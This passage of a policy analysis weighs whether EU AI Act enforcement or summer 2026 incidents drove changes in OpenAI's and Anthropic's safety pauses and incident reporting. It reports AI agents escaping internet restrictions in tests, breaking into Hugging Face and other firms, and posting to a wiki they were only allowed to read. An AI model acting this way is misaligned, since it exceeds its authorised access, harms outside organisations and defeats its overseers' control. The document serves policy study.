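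Comparing Meta with the signatories can still test whether signing the Code adds anything to the legal duties they share. Provisions found only in the Code are a better test of this than overall scores. Meta's 2026 framework covers loss of control, which both the Code and SB 53 list. It does not cover harmful manipulation, which the Code lists but SB 53 does not, and which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added. We would expect this pattern if the Code led signatories to adopt its list of risks while other pressures affected everyone. xAI is the exception, because it signed the safety chapter but did not give manipulation its own category. The evidence therefore modestly favours the view that signing affected which risks companies name.

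Researchers could improve the test by taking two public documents from each company, its last framework from before July 2025 and its latest one, and scoring both on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues published. This would supply the missing "before" scores and keep the criteria fixed. If Meta's score rose as much as those of the signatories, signing probably added little to what companies promise in public. If the signatories gained more, and mainly on points that only the Code requires, the evidence that signing had an effect would be much stronger.

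## Summer 2026: enforcement began as the companies' own incidents came to light

The Commission's enforcement powers over frontier developers began on 2 August 2026. Over the next two months, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, tightened security and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A researcher who compared their conduct before and after 2 August would find a large change and might attribute it to EU enforcement.

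But in late July both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents gave the companies a strong reason to make the same changes even if no law had required them.

| 2026 | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown AI agent | |
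| **20 July** | OpenAI traces the break-in to its own agents | |
| **By 23 July** | OpenAI notifies the Commission | |
| **30 July** | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three companies | |
| **2 August** | | EU enforcement powers begin |
| **18 August** | OpenAI announces a two-week halt to some training | |
| **31 August** | Anthropic announces pauses of its own | |
| **4–5 September** | Researchers reveal that OpenAI agents took over a German website; OpenAI promises rules for reporting such cases | |
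| **10 September** | OpenAI reports an incident involving Medicare to the Australian government | |
| **12 September** | Anthropic promises to admit embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI follows | |
| **Late September** | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | Six companies sign a White House accord |
| **October** | | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |

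OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. During internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The 16 and 20 July dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune's coverage of it. Anthropic's models also did their damage during cybersecurity tests.

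### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI's first pause came before enforcement began. On 20 July, the company said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had suspended access to a model built for long tasks. In limited internal use, the model had failed in ways pre-launch tests had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

Axios (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the August halt, tighter security and stricter monitoring to the break-in and gives no legal reason.

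Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's report of 26 August presented better monitoring as a way to prevent similar incidents. An internal team had noticed by 26 May that models were reaching the internet, but OpenAI let the tests continue, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. There is also an obvious explanation outside the EU for why OpenAI published so much detail. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive had publicly demanded "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

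Anthropic (August 2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It presented both steps as part of its safety work.

In late September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India (September 2026) traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around a restriction on internet access, while the Associated Press (September 2026) linked it to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026). Giving up a launch is costly, so the company was clearly under some constraint. The Code's rule on acceptable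 risk could have contributed, but the reported reason was the test results.

The promise to admit outside evaluators looks most like an EU effect, because outside evaluation is a distinctive provision of the Code. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. ANI (September 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. However, Amodei presented the promise as the first of three steps for managing the pace of AI progress. The other two were coordination within the industry and coordination between governments.

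Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes (both September 2026). It will make later studies harder in two ways. Meta, the best comparison for signatories of the Code, has now made the same new promises as they have. Also, a developer that brings in outsiders to check its work after September may be following the accord instead of the Code.

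None of the reported reasons for these changes is an EU legal duty. This is only moderate evidence against EU influence, because a company facing questions from a regulator may prefer to present its improvements as its own idea.

### Why 2 August is a poor dividing line

Researchers can check a before-and-after study by moving the dividing line to a date when the policy did not change. If the apparent effect is just as large there, the policy probably did not cause it. If the line moved from 2 August to 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, all the August and September changes would still fall after it, along with OpenAI's notification to the Commission and Anthropic's disclosure, so the apparent effect would be at least as large.

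OpenAI traced the break-in 13 days before enforcement began and announced its training halt 16 days after enforcement began. Companies often take weeks to respond to events like these, so either one could have been the main reason for the halt.

Enforcement also began less abruptly than the date suggests. The Commission's rules for evaluating models and conducting proceedings that can end in a fine entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Companies had known for two years that the powers were coming. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had also said publicly that information requests and access to models would become mandatory in August.

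The months before August also make a poor baseline, because US federal pressure was already growing in June. DW reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A researcher who treated early summer as normal would overlook caution that had nothing to do with the EU.

The same study would also make the opposite mistake. Both companies reported their incidents to the Commission in July, so the study would count those reports as part of the baseline, even though they are the conduct that EU law most plausibly influenced.

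### Telling the Commission before the public

On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July, and by 23 July the Commission had confirmed that it had received a notification, as reported in Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI therefore took at most three days to notify the Commission, which is within the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches and far less than the 15 days SB 53 allows. For Anthropic, we know only that the Commission heard first. Anthropic's tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), so how quickly it reported depends on when it discovered the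 break-ins.

OpenAI would have had reason to move quickly even without a deadline. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that Hugging Face had announced the attack and alerted the authorities before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was about to admit responsibility in public, and companies often warn governments before such announcements. It also had an existing contact with the Commission, having offered it access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

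Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required a report. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, except for tests in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI says that an unreleased internal research model did most of the damage.

- Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the exemption probably puts the case outside the Act's reporting rules.
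- European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties for that one.
- Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

If OpenAI's lawyers thought the exemption applied, the company reported for some other reason, such as to keep good relations with a regulator that was about to gain new powers. The law is a better explanation if they thought the exemption might not apply. An uncertain duty can still influence a cautious company, because filing a report takes little effort and failing to file one could lead to a fine.

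California could provide a useful check, since SB 53 was already in force. But we don't know whether either company also reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The companies may not have been required to report there. SB 53 treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and treats a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as one only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If OpenAI reported to the EU but not to California, the EU's broader definition of a serious incident would be a likely reason.

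### Incidents that outsiders revealed

OpenAI was less forthcoming about two other incidents. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board, according to research described in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* explains that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it.

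Independent researchers published these findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The Brussels Times and ABC Color both understood him to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have filed one on the wiki only after the researchers published. None of this coverage shows that OpenAI reported the wiki incident before outsiders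 exposed it.

The second incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report.

There are two plausible explanations for why OpenAI reported one incident quickly and the others late or not at all. The first is that the Act requires reports only of "serious" incidents and does not make clear how serious they must be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. If this explanation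 is right, EU law influenced what OpenAI left out as well as what it reported.

The other explanation is that OpenAI was responding to exposure. It reported quickly when the victim had already gone public, and it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode while no outsider had noticed it. The Hugging Face break-in fits both explanations because it was the most serious incident and also the most exposed. A serious incident that nobody outside the company had noticed would distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic's break-ins could be such a case if Anthropic discovered them before the three companies did.

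On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Of all the changes that summer, this one is closest to an EU duty. But OpenAI had promised it on 5 September, the day after the researchers published and two days before Regnier commented on the case, so public exposure was probably the immediate trigger. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. This shows that the Commission was following the changes, which it may yet influence, but is not evidence that it prompted them.

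### The Medicare incident

Australia has no law like the AI Act, so OpenAI's conduct there may give some idea of how it reports incidents without one. OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. That was between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out. In July, it took at most three days to report to the Commission.

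We would expect a longer delay if the EU's deadlines and fines made OpenAI faster. The delay is more striking because the Australian government runs Medicare, and companies have good reason to warn an affected organisation promptly, whether or not the law requires it.

But the two cases differ. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved, so journalists and investigators were already looking for the culprit. OpenAI may have faced no such pressure over Medicare. It may also have needed longer to establish what had happened, especially while investigating months of its agents' earlier activity. And it reported the Medicare incident five days after promising new reporting rules, so embarrassment over the German wiki may have sped up the report.

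The wiki incident also weakens the contrast. The wiki was a German website, but OpenAI does not appear to have reported the incident promptly. If the AI Act alone explained the speed in July, we would expect the same speed in the wiki case, unless OpenAI believed that incident was too minor to report.

A fairer test would compare when OpenAI told different governments about the same incident. If it told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and told governments without a reporting law a week later, the law would be a likely reason for the difference, since the incident's seriousness and publicity would be the same for all of them. If OpenAI told every government within the same hour, the EU deadline probably made little difference.

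### The AI Office's questions in October

The first EU action aimed at the incidents themselves became public in October. On 9 October, a panel of scientists that advises the European Commission held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

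Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing the Euronews report). The companies were therefore less willing to give the Commission everything it wanted than to tell it what had happened. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that a Commission official said the Act can apply when an escaped model affects the EU market, though the Commission had not found a breach.

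Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. If OpenAI or Anthropic now changes how it isolates models during tests, these requests will be a more convincing explanation than the general start of enforcement, because they concern specific practices. But the companies had begun to change their security in August, so a researcher would have to separate new measures from those already planned.

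### Two explanations for the summer

On one reading, the incidents explain nearly everything OpenAI did. It had suspended access to a model before EU enforcement began. Its later changes addressed failures it had just discovered, and it cited incidents and test results as its reasons. Without the AI Act, OpenAI would still have had agents that escaped its controls, an angry victim and a worried US government.

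On the other reading, EU law influenced only how quickly the companies reported and to whom. By July, both had been dealing with the Commission for months. OpenAI also knew on 20 July that the AI Office would be able to demand its internal records in 13 days. If OpenAI had kept quiet and the AI Office had later found out, the company could have faced a fine as well as bad publicity.

The two readings are compatible because one is mainly about the pauses and the other is about the reports. The incidents are a much better explanation for the pauses, but a rough calculation with Bayes' theorem shows that the evidence on the reports is close to balanced.

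Suppose a researcher starts with a confidence of 0.5 that EU law influenced how OpenAI reported. The researcher judges that a report to the Commission within three days had a probability of 0.9 if the law mattered and 0.5 if it did not, since OpenAI was about to go public anyway. Confidence rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. The researcher then gives the lack of prompt reports about the wiki and RubyGems incidents a probability of 0.4 if the law mattered and 0.7 if it did not, and confidence falls to about 0.51. The result depends on these judgements. For example, a researcher who thought both incidents too minor to report would not lower the figure.

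OpenAI's internal incident log for 20 to 23 July could settle much of the question. If an emergency plan written before July named the AI Office and a five-day deadline, and the log shows staff working to that deadline, EU law influenced how fast OpenAI reported. If the Commission first appears on the publicity plan's list of people to call before the announcement, the company was mainly managing publicity. Legal advice from those days would show whether OpenAI thought the testing exemption applied. The files about the wiki and RubyGems incidents would show whether anyone considered reporting them to the Commission, and why the company decided against it. For the pauses, the most useful record would be the minutes of the meetings that approved them, which would show whether anyone mentioned the AI Office before the decision.

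## What is filed with the AI Office and never published

Most of what a frontier developer writes to comply with the Code's safety chapter goes only to the AI Office. If EU law changed how OpenAI or Google tests its models, the best record of that change is probably in those files. Everyone else has to judge the EU's influence from what companies publish by choice or because another law requires it.

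### What the AI Office receives

The Code requires signatories to submit frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. The AI Office can also send any provider a request for information.

| Document | What it contains | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, forecasts, and who is responsible for which risks | Within five business days of internal approval, which must come at least two weeks before the model's launch | AI Office |
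| **Model Report** | Why the company considers the risks acceptable, test results, safeguards, and plans for future models | By market launch; updates within five business days of approval | AI Office |
| **Incident report** | What happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company responded; later, the root cause | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; then every four weeks until the company resolves the incident; final report within 60 days after that | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
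| **Answer to a request for information** | Whatever the AI Office asked for | By the deadline in the request | AI Office |

Some of this material would help explain why a company changed its practices. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a changelog with every new version of a framework or Model Report, describing how and why the company updated it. The Model Report must also describe how the company decided to release the model, and whether outside parties, such as evaluators or governments, influenced the decision. If a company postponed a launch because an evaluator asked for three more weeks, the Model Report should record that reason, while the public would see only the launch date.

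The dates in these files would help too. In each Model Report, a company describes the new safeguards it intends to add to future models. If OpenAI told the AI Office in spring 2026 that it planned the monitoring it introduced in August, the break-in at Hugging Face was not the original reason for it, though the break-in may have sped it up.

The most revealing document may be a signatory's yearly framework assessment, which must record any instances in which the signatory failed to follow its framework, with the reasons. The Code's rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention this assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, in case the AI Office wants to see them.

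Meta did not sign the Code, so it has not committed to filing any of these documents in this form. Even the AI Office may therefore find it hard to compare Meta's evidence of compliance with the signatories' reports.

### When the public sees a summary

Under the Code's Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to summarise the Model Report for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The measure does not cover incident reports or answers to the AI Office.

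The Code does not define when publication is "necessary", so in practice the company is the first to decide. OpenAI published a summary of its framework, but outsiders cannot tell how much the full version adds.

The AI Office cannot freely publish the rest, because the Code places everything that signatories send under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to protect confidential information. The Act's *Recital 167* explains what authorities should protect, including intellectual property, trade secrets, national security and the effective implementation of the Act.

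Article 78 also says that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Oxford Law Blogs argues that the rule still favours companies, because disclosure must be "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while a company can often block access just by asserting that something is a trade secret. This was a prediction, since the AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time.

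Confidentiality does not have to cover every fact about a filing. A company could reasonably object to the AI Office publishing its security measures, but it would have a much harder time arguing that the date it filed a Model Report is a trade secret.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) say the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August instead. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), so Mondaq may have used the date of the announcement.

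On 1 September, the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, but it did not name them or say where they were based. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the letters "simple requests for information" and said talks with all the companies were continuing (TecnoAndroid, *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*).

Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's original total better.

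The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and came with guidance on how to do the evaluations, according to Virkkunen. A researcher with a copy of this guidance could look for its wording and methods in later system cards. If a company adopted an unusual method from the guidance within a few months, the AI Office would be a likely reason.

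It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled each letter "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that a company may ignore a simple request about some AI systems, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, it describes the requests as legally binding. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also says that the Chinese companies received binding requests. If a company was free to refuse, its answer would be better evidence that it wanted to cooperate than that it was under legal pressure.

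The Commission has not published the questions, the answers or a full list of recipients, so we do not know whether Google, Meta or xAI received questions. The questions alone could change what a company does. For example, a company that has to explain how it chooses outside evaluators may hire a better one before it replies. Outsiders might notice the new evaluator without knowing that the AI Office had asked.

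Companies and the AI Office were also in private contact well before August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative". Companies may have agreed to changes during those informal talks, which would have left even less of a public record than the formal requests did.

### How secrecy distorts the evidence

In a hypothetical example, a researcher lists 20 safety practices at one company and asks how many changed after the EU duties began. Six visibly changed, four visibly did not, and the other ten appear only in confidential filings.

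Of the ten visible practices, 60% changed. But the share for all 20 depends on the ten that the researcher cannot see:

| If, among the hidden practices... | Total changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **None changed** | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| **The same proportion changed as among the visible ones** | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| **All changed** | 16 of 20 | 80% |

Without further assumptions, the researcher can say only that between 30% and 80% of the practices changed. The range is 50 percentage points wide because half the practices are hidden. If the AI Office revealed that three of the hidden practices had changed and one had not, the researcher would know of nine changes, six practices would still be hidden, and the range would narrow to between 45% and 75%.

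The 60% figure is right only if the hidden practices changed as often as the visible ones. But they may have changed less, because companies like to advertise improvements, or more, because several of the Code's most demanding requirements apply to documents that only the AI Office sees.

Secrecy also distorts comparisons between laws. If a company made five changes because of California's SB 53 and five because of EU rules, outsiders might see four of the SB 53 changes but only one of the EU changes, because SB 53 works mainly through publication. SB 53 would then appear four times as influential, although the two laws had the same effect.

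A supporter of the AI Act who says that companies changed a great deal in private has no more public evidence than a critic who says they changed nothing, so the existence of unpublished filings is not a reason to assume that the EU has had a large hidden effect.

Even if every filing became public, the filings would show how much had changed but would not establish the cause. If 13 of the 20 practices had changed, SB 53, competition or the incidents of summer 2026 could still explain some or all of those changes. The changelogs would help because they give reasons, though companies write those reasons for the regulator.

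### Training-data summaries are the public exception

One important EU duty does require publication. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must "publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train their models", in the Commission's words (quoted in Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). They must follow the AI Office's template, whether or not they have signed the Code.

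Seven months after this duty began, the best-known developers had not complied. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It reviewed five published summaries, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM, Swiss AI's for Apertus and Microsoft's for Phi. Only Microsoft's failed the paper's quality test, and the summary for Apertus earned top marks throughout.

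Small teams had written good summaries, so difficulty does not explain why the large companies had none. The Act's later deadline for older models does not fully explain it either, since OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-5.3-Codex only a month before the review.

This is some of the clearest public evidence on how EU law worked before enforcement. The legal duty to publish training-data summaries was apparently not enough to make the leading developers do so while the AI Office could not yet enforce it. Safety filings may be different, because a Model Report goes only to the AI Office, whereas a published training-data summary can help authors and publishers sue the company. Companies could therefore have filed complete Model Reports while they put off publishing the summaries.

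The summaries are also a fairly clean test of enforcement. If a company published nothing for a year and then released a summary on the EU template soon after the AI Office asked for one, the request would be the likely cause, because SB 53 does not require such a summary and the summer's incidents had little to do with training data.

The main rival explanation is AB 2013, a California law that since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. Such a page may therefore have nothing to do with the EU, and a company may have one without having published an EU summary.

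The format of a training data summary can help show whether a company wrote it for the EU or for California. The EU template requires a list of the web domains from which the company collected the most content, which AB 2013 does not. A page that follows the template and includes this list is good evidence of EU influence. A few paragraphs about "publicly available" and licensed data were more likely written for California.

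Even a completed EU summary may leave out information readers need. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) identify gaps in the template and a risk that companies will disclose too little. The number of companies that have published a summary therefore doesn't measure how much the public has learned.

### What California keeps confidential

California also receives documents that the public cannot read, including large developers' regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If SB 53 led a company to control such models more tightly, outsiders could miss that change as easily as one prompted by EU rules.

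ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that developers may also redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It warns companies not to redact so much that the disclosures lose their value.

Public evidence still favours California overall, because SB 53 generally requires companies to publish their frameworks and reports on new models. California and the EU are more alike on incidents, because companies in both places report them to a government office rather than to the public.

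California will soon publish more about these reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees covered by the law's whistleblower protections.

These totals could show how many incidents never become public. If journalists had found three critical incidents in a year and the state counted nine, outsiders would know they had seen only a third. But the totals would not show which company had an incident, how it responded or which law it was responding to. So few companies are large frontier developers that California may also have to keep the details vague to avoid identifying them.

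### The case for secrecy and the case against

Security is the best reason for keeping parts of the filings secret. A Model Report describes a model's safeguards and their limitations, and includes random samples from the tests. Samples from a biological weapons test could contain dangerous information. Publishing the weaknesses of a company's defences could also help someone steal its models.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern too. Under the Code, companies are asked to report how they will develop their models over the next six months and whether they have found new ways to make training more efficient. Competitors would learn a great deal from the answers, so a company that expected them to be published would probably answer vaguely.

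Secrecy may also make companies more candid with regulators, including about near misses. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a public report could still lead to lawsuits and bad headlines.

The argument against secrecy is that nobody outside the AI Office can check whether the system works. If the AI Office accepts a weak Model Report, independent scientists cannot point out the mistake. Voters and legislators cannot judge whether the rules achieve enough to justify their cost. Companies can still publicise the parts of their filings that make them look good.

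Other governments also lose useful evidence. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, argues that the filings could become the first record of how AI governance works inside frontier companies, and that the data could help improve rules "across all jurisdictions". That would require the AI Office to share at least some of what it learns. Prović works at the AI Office but was not speaking for it.

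Security is a strong reason to withhold test samples and details of defences, but a weak reason to withhold the date of a filing, the number of outside evaluators or whether a company has forecast its next risk tier. Publishing just these less sensitive facts would help researchers a good deal.

Margoni and King discuss a court case that suggests how to handle disputed material. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, which concerned an automated credit check, the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a court or authority, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking for it. The case was about privacy law, so it does not give the public a right to read Model Reports. But the AI Office could apply the same principle and judge each claim of secrecy itself.

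### How outsiders could learn more

Researchers could start by using a 2001 EU regulation that gives EU residents a right to request documents held by the Commission, which normally has 15 working days to reply. The Commission must refuse if releasing a document would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies releasing it. EU courts have also allowed the Commission to presume that whole files from competition investigations are confidential, and it might claim the same for the AI Office's files.

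A request for a complete Model Report would therefore probably fail. A request for a list of filings with their dates has a better chance, and the regulation also allows the Commission to release part of a document. The changelogs are worth requesting because they are short and give reasons for changes. Even a heavily redacted changelog could show that a company added outside evaluation to its framework in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

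The AI Office could also publish totals, as California will. It could report how many signatories' frameworks contain a forecast, how many Model Reports involved an outside evaluator, and how both numbers have changed since 2025. Because there are few frontier signatories, readers could sometimes guess which company a number refers to, but that would do little harm for facts of this kind.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who must oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risks at a company. It sets out what companies should do but doesn't report what their frameworks say. The AI Office could use it as a checklist for each framework it holds and publish how many meet each point. If it scored the first and latest versions of each framework, the totals would also show change over time.

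Whistleblowers could explain why a company acted, which documents often do not. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the AI Office has a tool for confidentially reporting suspected breaches. But the reports go to the regulator, not the public. They would also be one-sided, because employees are more likely to report a broken rule than an improved safeguard.

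The people who probably know most have the weakest legal protection. Prović notes that the EU's whistleblower directive likely does not protect employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk, but METR lists only the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues as recipients of protected reports. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a catastrophic danger to the AI Office might therefore have neither protection. The Code gives a policy of not retaliating against such people as an example of a healthy risk culture, but that is much weaker than a legal right.

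Illinois's new law may give employees a more public way to disclose violations. METR points out that one provision protects employees who do so in good faith but doesn't specify whom they must tell. It may therefore cover disclosures to journalists.

The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will also be partly public. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a large developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe any material departures from the required procedures and the reasons for them. Signatories of the Code record this kind of information in their private self-assessments, but in Illinois an outside auditor will check it.

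The audits will be most useful for checking whether companies keep promises that have become burdensome. They will be less useful for measuring what the EU changed, because they begin more than two years after the EU duties did and cover compliance with Illinois law. They could also worsen the existing bias by making the effects of American laws easier to see while the EU filings remain confidential.

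Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the regulator own a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls about safety. She argues that companies now largely decide for themselves which of these choices to disclose and how to describe them. Under her proposal, they would have to state and justify their choice at each point, but would remain free to choose.

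One of her examples is from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When researchers test whether a model can do something dangerous, it may refuse, which does not show whether it has the ability. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. Another company might count them as failures and report a lower level of danger for a similar model, which would mislead readers who compared the two scores.

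A fixed list would let researchers compare the same decision across companies and over time. If several signatories changed how they count refusals soon after the AI Office questioned them about it, and other companies did not, that would be useful evidence of EU influence. But the proposal is for a future revision of the Code, so the list would not cover choices companies made before the EU rules applied. Researchers would have to reconstruct those choices from old system cards, as Martino Lena did for her examples, or from files the AI Office already holds.
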